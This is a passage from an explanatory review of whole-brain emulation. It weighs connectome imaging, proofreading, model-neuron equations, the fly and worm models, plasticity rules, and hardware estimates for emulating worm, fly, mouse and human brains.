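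Codes become less distinctive as more cells are labelled. In simulations based on the codes they observed, Park and colleagues found that half the cells in a group of about 5,000 would have a unique code. A million cells would have only about 100,000 unique codes. Software that compares only nearby fragments can work despite many repeated codes, but the repeats would make it hard to identify an axon that reappears on the other side of the brain.

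Delivery is a bigger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a promising virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells, and a neuron that takes up none of the proteins has no barcode. They also calculate that with a 25-protein code, about 10 million neurons in a human brain, only about one in 8,000, would share a code with a neuron they connect to. But this assumes that every neuron takes up the viruses and that all codes are equally likely. In the mouse sample, each protein appeared in 22% of labelled cells on average, and many of the repeated codes consisted of a single protein.

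### PATHFINDER and other automatic proofreaders

Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, learns what neurons normally look like. Schons says the network learned from thousands of neurons that people had already checked. According to *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, the system first segments the images and finds various ways to assemble the fragments. It then judges whether the resulting shapes are plausible, much as a proofreader might reject an axon that suddenly turns back on itself or a cell with two bodies.

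Januszewski and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex. A multi-beam electron microscope took the images, and an ion beam removed thin layers of tissue between scans. PATHFINDER's error rate was about a tenth that of the best earlier methods. The researchers estimate that people could proofread up to 84 times as much tissue per hour as earlier plans for mapping a whole mouse brain had assumed.

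Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. Motta and colleagues (2019) spent 4,000 hours on a block of mouse cortex measuring 90 by 90 by 60 micrometres, which is about 120 cubic micrometres an hour. The two projects did not correct their maps to exactly the same standard, but the difference in speed is large enough to show progress.

At PATHFINDER's rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours to proofread. At $10 an hour, this would cost $74 million, or about a dollar per neuron. A human brain would still take about 18 billion hours, or a year's work for nine million people. Proofreading would have to become about 2,400 times faster than PATHFINDER's rate to map a human brain in the time a mouse brain would take at that rate.

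Other automatic methods have been less dramatic. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system that learned from earlier human corrections and added its own merges directly to the map of an invertebrate's brain. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests whether general-purpose language models can recognise pictures of wrongly joined neurons and do other proofreading tasks. *Probe-EM* (July 2026) reported that a new way of tracing selected neurons had reduced manual proofreading time by 33.4%. Its starting point differs from PATHFINDER's, so the percentages are not comparable, but researchers were still trying to reduce manual work more than a year after Google's result.

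### Whether proofreading is still the bottleneck

In their executive summary, Zanichelli and colleagues call proofreading "an important bottleneck", particularly for mammals. But in their overview of connectomics, they write that AI has cut its cost to about that of imaging, which makes complete maps of a cubic millimetre affordable.

The second claim is easy to reproduce. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion by 84 gives $83–250 million, close to its imaging estimate of $200–300 million. But this applies the best result from one sample of cortex to a whole brain. PATHFINDER used very good images, and other regions and poorer images may produce more errors. In their chapter on methods, Zanichelli and colleagues add that others still have to validate the result and show that it holds for different kinds of data.

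For now, the claim that proofreading is a bottleneck has better support, because in the maps made so far, researchers have corrected fewer than 2% of the mouse neurons and fewer than 1% of the human ones. Even if the costs become equal, proofreading would still take up a large part of a mouse map's budget and require millions of hours.

Schons's $100 million estimate is harder to reach than equal costs. Imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes would alone exceed that budget, so the estimate depends on expansion microscopy making imaging much cheaper. Proofreading would also have to be nearly automatic, but Januszewski and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on electron-microscope images, and E11 Bio tested its barcodes on tissue expanded fivefold instead of sixteenfold. Nobody has yet shown that the methods work together on a large sample. There is some reason to expect they can, since flood-filling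 networks worked on LICONN images as well as electron-microscope images. The estimate is a plausible target for a later mouse map, but there is little evidence that the first one could be made for that price.

### X-rays and expanded tissue

X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so researchers using them could avoid most of the cutting and lose fewer sections. In 2023, Logan Collins, who spoke at the Foresight workshops, proposed combining X-ray imaging with expansion microscopy. Expanding the tissue would make the synapses large enough to see, and a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, would image it quickly.

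Researchers have tested parts of this idea separately. Kuan and colleagues (2020) used X-rays to image fly and mouse tissue in blocks up to a millimetre long with a resolution better than 100 nanometres. Bosch and colleagues (2023) resolved single synapses at better than 40 nanometres, but had to freeze the sample and embed it in a special resin to protect it from radiation. Neither team used expanded tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the combination as theoretical and say it would need much better detectors.

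Synchrotrons can image tissue quickly at lower resolution. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific collaboration, aims to use them to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres, with no plans to resolve synapses. It has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, and at that rate an unexpanded human brain would take a little over two years.

Expanding the brain 16-fold in each direction would improve the effective resolution from 300 nanometres to about 19. But it would also increase the volume by 16³, or about 4,100 times, and imaging that at the same speed would take more than 9,000 years. SYNAPSE hopes to become 12 times as fast in its next phase, which would reduce this to about 780 years. Collins's scheme would therefore need many beamlines working in parallel. It would also need proof that X-rays give enough contrast in tissue that is mostly water and gel.

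### Microscopes for a whole brain

At 10 nanometres per voxel, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels. A 91-beam electron microscope that averages 200 million voxels a second would take about 80 years to image it running continuously, or 80 microscope-years. Twenty such microscopes would take about four years.

In the memo on emulation and AI, djbinder writes as though 20 microscopes had already done this. The figure is a projection by Zanichelli and colleagues, and nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at that resolution. djbinder uses it to estimate the work for a human brain, which is about 2,400 times as large:

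| Method | Mouse, microscope-years | Human, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN at the speed already shown | about 370 | 900,000 |
| LICONN's resolution with faster optics | about 7 | 16,000 |

Wellcome's authors were less optimistic about electron microscopes. They estimated that 30,000 machines would need a decade for a human brain, or 300,000 microscope-years.

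djbinder's lowest figure, 16,000, depends on a microscope that does not exist. It combines LICONN's resolution with the speed of ExA-SPIM, a microscope that captures up to 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as many as LICONN. ExA-SPIM has imaged whole mouse brains in a day, but only at a resolution of a few hundred nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a new lens and greater expansion could bring this to 50–150 nanometres, which is still coarser than LICONN's 20. A lens that captures finer detail usually covers a smaller area, so engineers may have to give up some of the speed to reach the resolution. Each additional round of staining for molecules would also add to the imaging time.

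The estimate is still useful as a rough target for equipment designers. If they met it, 16,000 microscopes, each much simpler than an electron microscope, could image a human brain in a year. The memo's laboratory plans are less reliable. In an appendix written mostly by an AI model, a one-millimetre block of brain expands to 16 centimetres on each side. A 16-fold expansion would make it 16 millimetres, so the appendix overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold.

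### Storing the images

Imaging a mouse brain at 10 nanometres per voxel and two bytes per voxel would produce about one exabyte of data, or a million terabytes. Wellcome's figure of 500 petabytes is half that, which would fit one byte per voxel. A human brain would produce 2–2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. The one-cubic-millimetre human sample already takes up 1.4 petabytes.

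With larger voxels of 25 nanometres, a mouse brain would need only 64 petabytes of storage, but the thinnest axons would be two voxels wide and harder to follow. Li and colleagues (2024) instead compressed electron-microscope images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to reconstruct. This way, a mouse brain would fit into about 8 petabytes and a human brain into roughly 20 exabytes.

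A large computing centre could also move the data. To image a human brain in a year, microscopes would have to produce about 600 terabits a second, or 5 terabits a second after compression. Google has demonstrated 13,000 terabits a second inside a data centre. But each molecular label adds another set of images, so a scan with 30 labels would produce 30 times as much data.

Li and colleagues judged their compression by whether software could still trace the neurons. Compressed images may lose smaller structures that tracing does not require, such as the packets of transmitter inside a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the first whole-brain projects to keep much of the raw data because nobody yet knows which of these details a model will need.

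## Turning a wiring diagram into working neurons

A connectome cannot run on a computer by itself. It shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but a modeller also needs to know how strongly each synapse acts and how the receiving cell responds. Koene of Carboncopies calls this the "translation challenge". Rao reports that Koene told the 2024 workshop it was an important missing link, one step beyond reconstructing the brain in 3D. In 2023 Koene had said that the possible combinations of parameters multiply explosively as a model grows, and that small errors accumulate. The Foresight Institute reports that he wanted researchers to work on this problem instead of merely collecting more data.

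The 2024 hi-fi group listed the "translation problem" as a bottleneck alongside imaging and data processing. One suggestion was to train a neural network to predict a cell's electrical behaviour from its structure, using cells for which researchers had measured both. David Dalrymple of Oxford University outlined a similar approach in 2023. He would use expansion microscopy and fluorescent antibodies to identify the receptors at each synapse. Experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, would help relate structure to behaviour. AI would then fill in the parameters of a brain scanned after death.

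Zanichelli and colleagues point out that most connectomes lack the molecular labels that such a translation would need. Schons calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". Until it works, modellers have to take the missing values from other studies, assume that many cells share the same values, or adjust them until the model behaves as they want.

### The equations of a model neuron

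The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that produces spikes. Inputs push its voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting value. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. In the version that Philip Shiu and colleagues used for the fly, two equations describe each neuron:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*rest)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

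Here *v* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *V*rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the combined effect of recent input. *T* and *τ* set how quickly the voltage and the input fade, and are 20 and 5 milliseconds. When a connected neuron fires, *g* jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by an amount *w*:

*w* = ± number of synapses × 0.275 mV

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. The receiving neuron fires when *v* reaches −45 millivolts, then cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

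Solving the equations for one incoming spike shows that the voltage rises by at most about 16% of the jump in *g*. A single synapse therefore raises the voltage by about 0.043 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The number of synapses is the only number that comes from the connectome.

This is a point neuron, so an input at the tip of a branch counts as much as one beside the cell body. Its spikes are also written into the rules. Hodgkin-Huxley models instead represent the ion channels, pores in the membrane that let charged particles through:

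*C* d*v*/d*t* = *I* − Σ *G*k *p*k (*v* − *E*k)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge and *I* is the incoming current. For each type of channel *k*, *G*k is the channels' maximum conductance, *p*k is the share of it open at a given moment, and *E*k is the voltage at which their current stops. Further equations describe how the channels open and close as the voltage changes, producing spikes. In a compartment model, each piece of the cell has its own voltage equation, and current flows between neighbouring pieces.

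Every type of channel adds several parameters, which can differ between cells and even between parts of one cell. Schons estimates that a simple neuron model has 100 to 10,000 parameters and says more detailed models often have millions. At 10,000 per neuron, a model of a mouse brain would have 700 billion parameters, roughly as many as the largest AI models of late 2025, and a model of a human brain would have 860 trillion.

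Modellers can greatly reduce the number of cell properties they have to find by assuming that cells are alike. Three models published in the last four months of 2024 made different compromises. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron in the fly's brain the same properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, let properties differ between cell types and trained the model on a visual task. Lei Ma's team modelled fewer neurons in far more detail in BAAIWorm, described in the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*.

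| Model | Coverage | Neuron model | Source of the missing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Fly brain, 127,400 neurons | Identical spiking point neurons | Earlier studies, plus one adjustable number |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Fly motion vision in one eye, 45,669 neurons | Mostly point neurons, without spikes | Training of 734 adjustable numbers |
| BAAIWorm | Worm, 136 of about 300 neurons | Compartment models with 14 types of ion channel | Fitting to recordings |

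### Feeding and grooming in the fly model

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube through which it eats. Shiu and colleagues simulated the taste of sugar by making the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the model fire 10 to 200 times a second. The number of responding neurons rose from 45 at the lowest rate to 455 at the highest. They included MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly, which fits how real flies bend the proboscis towards food.

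Sugar's activation of MN9 is weak evidence on its own because Shiu and colleagues had chosen the strength of a synapse to produce that result, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which reuses the model's equations. But the result also depended on the wiring. MN9 responded in all 100 simulations with the real connection strengths and in only one of 100 when the team shuffled them.

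Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond and that eight could activate MN9. Five of the ten were necessary for the normal reaction to sugar, and the model identified three of those five at the team's chosen threshold.

For a broader test, the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and ten did. Four of the other 95 did too, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, only 14 types caused movement, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. The more impressive result is that the model found ten of those 14 with only one false alarm.

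Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the screen of 106 types, where most answers were negative, the figure was 84%.

The best evidence comes from a prediction about taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e, which respond to low concentrations of salt. Researchers had thought that these neurons attracted flies to salt, but in the model they inhibited MN9. The model also predicted that they could not block the response to strong sugar, whereas neurons that sense bitterness could. Shiu and colleagues then activated each kind of neuron in living flies. Both kinds suppressed the response to a weak sugar solution, but only the bitter-sensing neurons stopped flies from responding to a strong one.

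Sugar and water also appeared to share much of a pathway in the model. At rates that drove MN9 equally strongly, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. The team silenced six types of neuron that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, and silencing five of them had the predicted effect. Of five other types that responded to water in the model but appeared unnecessary, four proved unnecessary when tested.

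The team also tested the model on a separate circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae when neurons in them sense movement. When the team activated 147 of these sensory neurons in the model, activity reached all four types of neuron already known to link them to grooming. Two groups of the sensory neurons connect to one of those types, aBN1, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, though the wiring diagram alone might suggest that both would. Calcium imaging confirmed the prediction. Three inhibitory neurons appear to cancel the second group's effect, but the team had tested that explanation only in the model.

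The model's neurons are silent until the experimenter stimulates some of them. Inhibitory neurons therefore have no ongoing activity to suppress, and the model wrongly predicted that activating one of them, Phantom, would not make the fly extend its proboscis. Real flies do extend it, probably because Phantom silences a second inhibitory neuron that otherwise suppresses the motor pathway.

The model also leaves out neuropeptides, hunger and other internal states, the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, neurons that do not spike, and gap junctions, which carry electrical current directly between cells. It failed to predict the role of a cell type called Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues suppressed a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea, this affected feeding much as silencing the cells did. This suggests that Usnea signals through neuropeptides, which the connectome does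 not capture.

Schons writes that the model's firing rates and rhythms were in line with those of real flies, but Shiu and colleagues consider its absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate and warn that it may reproduce precise timing poorly. They mainly tested which neurons take part in a response and whether they promote or suppress it. The wiring and the type of transmitter turned out to be surprisingly informative about both.

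*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) reimplements the original model using a version of the fly connectome with 139,248 neurons and somewhat different settings. It fully reproduced eight of 13 benchmark results from the original study, partly reproduced three and failed to reproduce two. Because the settings differ, this is not a strict replication, but it suggests that some of the results depend on choices such as which weak connections to include and which neurons count as inhibitory.

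### Training a model of the fly's visual system

Lappalainen and colleagues asked whether they could use a circuit's known task to work out the numbers missing from its connectome. They chose motion detection, which biologists understand unusually well in the fly. The circuit repeats across the eye, so the team combined reconstructions of small areas into a standard pattern and copied it across 721 columns, each handling one point in the field of view.

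The resulting network had more than 1.5 million connections. To limit the number of parameters, the team assumed that all neurons of one type respond alike and that all synapses from one given type to another have the same strength. This left them to estimate a resting voltage and a response time for each of 64 cell types, plus about 600 synaptic strengths. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate well over a million parameters.

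They showed the network video clips and adjusted the parameters until it could estimate how the image was moving. A second, smaller network read the estimate from the neurons' current activity alone, so the model of the fly had to compare past and present images itself. The team never trained the model on recordings from a fly, so they could use such recordings, from 26 published studies, as an independent test.

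Because different sets of parameters might perform the task equally well, the team trained 50 models with the same wiring and focused on the best ten. Fly visual neurons respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening, and experiments had already established which for 32 types. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32 types, while the best model was right for 30. The models also predicted correctly which cells detect motion (T4 and T5) and which features those cells respond to.

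The team then removed components one at a time to find out which ones mattered. With the full connectome but random values for the other parameters, the network still predicted most preferences for light or dark, but it predicted the direction of motion poorly. It was also not enough to train the network with only a list of which cell types connect, or to treat all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another. The model therefore had to distinguish between cell types, whereas Shiu and colleagues did well with identical neurons in the feeding circuit.

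The 50 models shared the full wiring and a task but did not reach a single solution. Real T4c cells respond to upward motion, but the models fell into three groups, in which these cells preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, a difference of less than 0.4%, so a modeller without recordings would have had little reason to trust the correct group. Knowing the preference of T4c in a living fly was enough to select that group, and this also gave the correct behaviour for two cell types that feed into T4c. A few well-chosen recordings may therefore help greatly in choosing between models with the same wiring.

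Lappalainen and colleagues tested when the method should work, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied only which units were connected, then trained the copies on the same task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, activity in the copies had a median correlation of 0.85 with activity in the originals. When 80% existed, the median correlation was 0.38. Adding rough measurements of connection strength raised it above 0.9 at every connection density. Real brains have sparse connections, which should help, but the result also gives microscopists a reason to measure the molecules that indicate a synapse's strength.

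The approach is harder to extend to brain regions whose task nobody can state precisely. Motion detection has a correct answer for every video clip, but there is no such answer for most of what a mouse's cortex does. The fly's visual system also performs other tasks, so training the model only on motion detection may give some neurons the wrong properties. The model also leaves out gap junctions and neuromodulation.

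### BAAIWorm

In BAAIWorm, Lei Ma's team modelled each neuron in much more biological detail, dividing it into compartments less than 2 micrometres long. The model also includes muscles and a body in simplified fluid, so the worm's movements change what its sensory neurons detect.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the team checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against recordings made with fine glass electrodes. The team assigned parameters to the other cells by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings. The program could set synaptic properties without strictly following the known transmitters.

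The simulated worm moves in zigzags through a chemical gradient. Removing the neurons' fibres, synapses or gap junctions from the model disrupted its activity and impaired forward movement, so the network contributes to the behaviour. This partly answers critics' objection to the "uploaded" fly, whose body model could already walk.

The match with neural activity is harder to interpret. The team compared the correlations between pairs of neurons in the model with those in the animal and found a mean squared error of 0.076. That means a typical error of about 0.28, which is fairly large for correlations, since they range from −1 to 1. Because the program had adjusted the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, even a close match would partly reflect that adjustment. Perturbation experiments would be a harder test.

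BAAIWorm also reproduces only one kind of behaviour, so *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of a particular behavioural regime rather than a digital twin of the nervous system. The paper does class the fly model as a whole-brain model, though one with very simplified neurons. No existing model combines BAAIWorm's detail with the fly model's coverage.

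### Why the worm still has no full emulation

Schons says that critics commonly cite the worm as an objection to brain emulation. They argue that if an emulation mainly needs a map, the worm should have been emulated long ago, since it has so few neurons and its map dates from 1986.

Emulation enthusiasts helped create this objection. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, set out to reproduce the worm from its molecules to its behaviour. Popular Science's *OpenWorm Is An Open-Source Virtual Worm, Accurate In Every Way* (2013) quotes the project's founders as saying that people who could not model a worm would have no chance of understanding the human brain. The accuracy claimed in the headline was still a goal. More than a decade later, OpenWorm's simulated worm could perform basic movements but could not follow a scent or learn. Its neurons sent signals to its muscles but received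 none back from the body, a gap volunteers were working to close.

In earlier attempts, Niebur and Erdös modelled the worm's locomotion in 1991, and Suzuki and colleagues simulated its motor control in 2005, using machine learning to fill in unmeasured biological values. The Nemaload project, which set out to use optogenetics, ran from 2011 to 2013.

Zanichelli and colleagues attribute these disappointments mainly to missing data. Researchers first used optogenetics in the worm in 2005, decades after work on the map began. Electrode recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's modellers had to infer many values from related channels in other species. The 1986 map combined data from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Later maps are better, but their coverage of gap junctions is often incomplete.

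Schons adds that a small animal can still be difficult to study. The worm's movement hampers recording, and its outer layer blocks many of the dyes used in expansion microscopy. Its synapses are also chemically complex. Despite the worm's tiny nervous system, the receiving side of its synapses has about half as many proteins as in mammals.

Another explanation is organisational. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that no laboratory had all the necessary skills, from imaging to computational physics, and called for an institute devoted to the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues note that laboratories collect data for their own questions and in different formats, and that nobody maintains an agreed list of the measurements modellers need.

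These replies are convincing as an account of the past. But they also support part of the critics' case, because they show that a connectome is far from sufficient, and a mouse or human emulation would have to rely on structure much more heavily than a worm model does. The fly partly supports the defenders. It has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet a very simple model predicts parts of its feeding and grooming circuits, so the number of neurons is evidently not the main obstacle. But predicting which neurons take part in feeding is much easier than reproducing everything an animal does, so this does not show that the fly is close to being emulated.

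If the data explanation is right, models should improve sharply once researchers measure how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs, as Haspel and colleagues have proposed doing. If the models still fail after that, a shortage of recordings will not be enough to explain the failure.

### The dispute over biological detail

Speakers at the Foresight workshops disagreed about what was missing from current neuron models. Renaud Jolivet wanted to include glia, which he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Non-neuronal cells make up a smaller share of the largest mapped samples, about two-thirds of the 50,000 cells in the human sample and around 40% in the mouse sample.

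The number of glia is weak evidence of whether they process information. Jolivet's stronger argument is that glia have many functions, change their structure and may contribute to computation, yet modellers have almost no equations for them. A connectome project usually captures their shapes because the microscope images everything in the tissue, but modellers do not know how to use those shapes.

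Dmitri Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation proposed starting from a theory of what neurons are for. In his view, existing models are either too simple or too detailed for emulation. Most treat a neuron as a device that receives inputs and passes on an output, but he suggested that it is a feedback controller, like a thermostat, which acts on its surroundings and uses the results to adjust what it does next. Such a neuron could learn from signals available at its own synapses, without the error signals that engineers send backwards through artificial networks to train them.

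Chklovskii's group hopes to derive a standard unit from this principle and place one at every node of a connectome. If the theory is right, modellers could calculate much of a neuron's behaviour instead of measuring it. The 2008 roadmap, by contrast, assumed that a sufficiently detailed copy would work even if nobody understood its purpose. Chklovskii said his framework agrees with physiological observations, but the workshop reports describe no test in which it predicted the activity of a mapped circuit better than an ordinary model.

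The experimental case is strongest for neuropeptides and other modulators, given the Usnea result in the fly and the stimulation experiments in the worm. A worm peptide called NLP-40 can trigger a response within seconds, while other peptides act over hours. Modellers often treat these modulators as slow background signals, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes them yet.

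Schons thinks that any viable emulation has to include some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and plasticity. That is more than the web edition of the 2025 report requires for a minimal brain emulation. Schons also warns that modeling one neuron's activity might require hundreds of molecular labels, which would make scanning a large brain much more laborious.

Zanichelli and colleagues call what detail to include a strictly empirical question. Their plan to start with small animals would let modellers test which information improves a model's predictions. The worm may be the only animal in which modellers could include nearly everything and see when more detail stops helping. Lappalainen and colleagues did a small version of this experiment by removing parts of the connectome and comparing the results.

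This is the right approach, but the list it produces will depend on the model's purpose. A model without neuropeptides can predict the first second of feeding but be useless for predicting how hunger changes a fly's behaviour over a day. Unless researchers decide beforehand what a model must predict, supporters of emulation can answer every failure by saying that the model needed more detail.

### Plasticity and the rules of learning

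All three models keep their connections fixed while they run. In a sceptical LessWrong memo, djbinder argues that this hides the hardest part of translating structure into function, which the memo calls functionalization. The memo distinguishes a neuron's fast response to its inputs from the slower rules by which those inputs change the neuron and its synapses.

| Process | Timescale |
|---|---|
| Response to an input | Milliseconds |
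| Temporary strengthening or weakening of a synapse | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds |
| Lasting change in a synapse's strength | Minutes to hours |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks |

djbinder considers the fast responses probably tractable because biologists have tested the equations for decades. Slower processes depend on more molecular machinery, and biologists understand them less well.

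The leaky integrate-and-fire equations show why a model with fixed synapses cannot learn in the ordinary sense. Its connection strengths, *w*, are the same after an experience as before it. Its voltages do change, so activity circulating among neurons could hold information for a short time, but once that activity dies away the model returns to its original state. djbinder expects such an emulation to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. A model that learns also needs a rule of this kind:

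new *w* = old *w* + change due to recent activity and the state of the cell

Modellers already have candidate rules for how synapses change strength. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. Rules like this reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in standard patterns. It is uncertain whether they also hold for the irregular activity of a living brain.

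*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* shows that modellers can add learning to the fly model of Shiu and colleagues. The learning rule had to come from elsewhere, because neither the connectome nor the original model contains one. The result weakens the argument that connectome models inherently cannot learn. It does not show that flies use the same rule or that the rule would work throughout the brain.

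To find the real rules for how synapses change with learning, researchers would ideally examine a synapse in molecular detail, let the animal learn something, and examine the same synapse again. Electron and expansion microscopy rule this out because both destroy the living tissue, so each synapse can be captured at only one moment. Researchers can compare animals killed before and after training, but this shows only how the groups differ, not how a particular synapse changed. Cells in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, though they may not behave as they would in a brain.

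djbinder also argues that learning is sensitive to small molecular differences. Sleep loss impairs the storage of memories, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair their formation, and a variant of a single enzyme, COMT, measurably affects how people think. By contrast, some people can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue. djbinder concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably remain coherent but drift away from the original person, much as if it were taking a drug for a long time.

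The comparison is suggestive but not entirely fair, because losing one region is very different from changing a molecule throughout the brain. And benzodiazepines work by strengthening fast inhibitory signals, so their effect on memory is partly evidence that the fast responses have to be accurate too.

A useful dataset would record how neurons of a given type and state change after receiving particular inputs for a set time. djbinder doubts that anyone could work this out from brain scans, which average over thousands or millions of neurons. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to measure their molecules. They could also run molecular simulations, but djbinder estimates that each simulated measurement would now cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one.

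The memo estimates that a million physical measurements would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. That is about $100 per measurement in the first case and $50–100 in the second, so the range mostly reflects uncertainty about how many measurements researchers would need. Testing 100 types of neuron in ten states, with 100 input patterns and ten time intervals, would take a million measurements. Testing ten times as many cell types and input patterns would take 100 million. An AI model wrote most of the appendix containing the detailed calculation, and the memo gives no firm basis for choosing one total over the other.

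djbinder expects this to be closer to a one-time expense than a cost for every brain, on the assumption that people differ mostly in their wiring and share nearly the same rules. The COMT example points the other way. If one genetic variant can change how a person thinks, an emulation of a particular person might need rules adjusted to that person's genes. djbinder accepts that the experimental route would then plausibly require new measurements on neurons from genetically different people.

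## Computers needed to run an emulation

A computer running a brain emulation has to store the current state of every neuron and synapse, such as voltages and connection strengths, and update it thousands of times for each second of brain activity. Storage is already one of the main difficulties in running a large brain model, and rules for learning would add to the data stored for each synapse. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 arithmetic operations a second. The range is wide because researchers have not settled how much biological detail an emulation needs.

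Researchers have enough computing power to model small animals but lack the data. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues consider the main hardware limits to be memory and the links between chips, rather than processing speed.

### Memory and the links between chips

Large brain models increasingly run on GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that also run most AI models. A GPU can do many calculations at once, but only on data it has fetched from memory. When a neuron on one chip fires, that chip must also send a signal to every other chip that holds one of the neuron's target cells.

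Processors have improved much faster than the parts that supply them with data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. At those rates, processors become about 240 times as fast in a decade, memory 10 times and links 5 times. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

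Brain models suffer more than most programs from this gap, which engineers call the memory wall, because they do very little arithmetic on each piece of data. In an appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder works through a human brain with 170 trillion synapses, 16 bytes of data per synapse and 10,000 updates a second:

170 trillion × 16 bytes × 10,000 ≈ 27 exabytes a second

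An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, can read about 3 terabytes a second. About 34,000 H100s could store the data and 209,000 could do the arithmetic, but reading the data fast enough would take 9 million. Cremonesi and colleagues similarly found in a 2020 study that memory speed and delays in the links were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron model they tested.

At the 2023 Foresight workshop, Michael Andregg argued that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication. He considered processors, memory and links separately and, according to the Foresight Institute, put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. To see what that could mean, suppose that every neuron fires once a second and has to send a separate four-byte message to each synapse:

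170 trillion messages × 32 bits ≈ 5.4 million gigabits a second

At Andregg's price, the equipment would cost about $54 million. A sensible design would need far fewer messages, because one message can serve all of a neuron's synapses on the same chip. Delays are harder to reduce by spending more, and they matter because chips have to wait for each other's spikes before they can continue. Andregg still thought the computing might be easier than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough, and he expected the requirements to drop within five to ten years.

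### Estimates for each organism

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two kinds of model. One uses point neurons with simple synapses. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. For a mouse, they estimate that each neuron needs 15–30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3–4 million operations a second. The low figures are presumably for the point-neuron model and the high figures for the five-compartment model. The table also applies these figures to the other organisms, but this is only a rough guide because the number of synapses per neuron varies.

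| Organism | Memory | Chips with 80 GB each | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 4.5–9 megabytes | 1 | 0.1–1.2 billion |
| Fruit fly | 2–4 gigabytes | 1 | 40–560 billion |
| Mouse | 1–2 terabytes | 14–27 | 20–280 trillion |
| Human | 1.3–2.6 petabytes | 16,000–32,000 | 26–340 quadrillion |

Schons gives similar numbers for the simplest neurons, about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, which would reduce the count to four to eight chips for a mouse and 4,500 to 9,000 for a human. The El Capitan supercomputer, with 5.4 petabytes of memory, could already hold the human model.

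The five-compartment model needs about 13 times as much arithmetic as the point-neuron model but only twice as much memory, because most of the memory goes to synapses. If the human brain has 170 trillion synapses, each neuron has about 2,000 on average, which take up 32 kilobytes at 16 bytes each.

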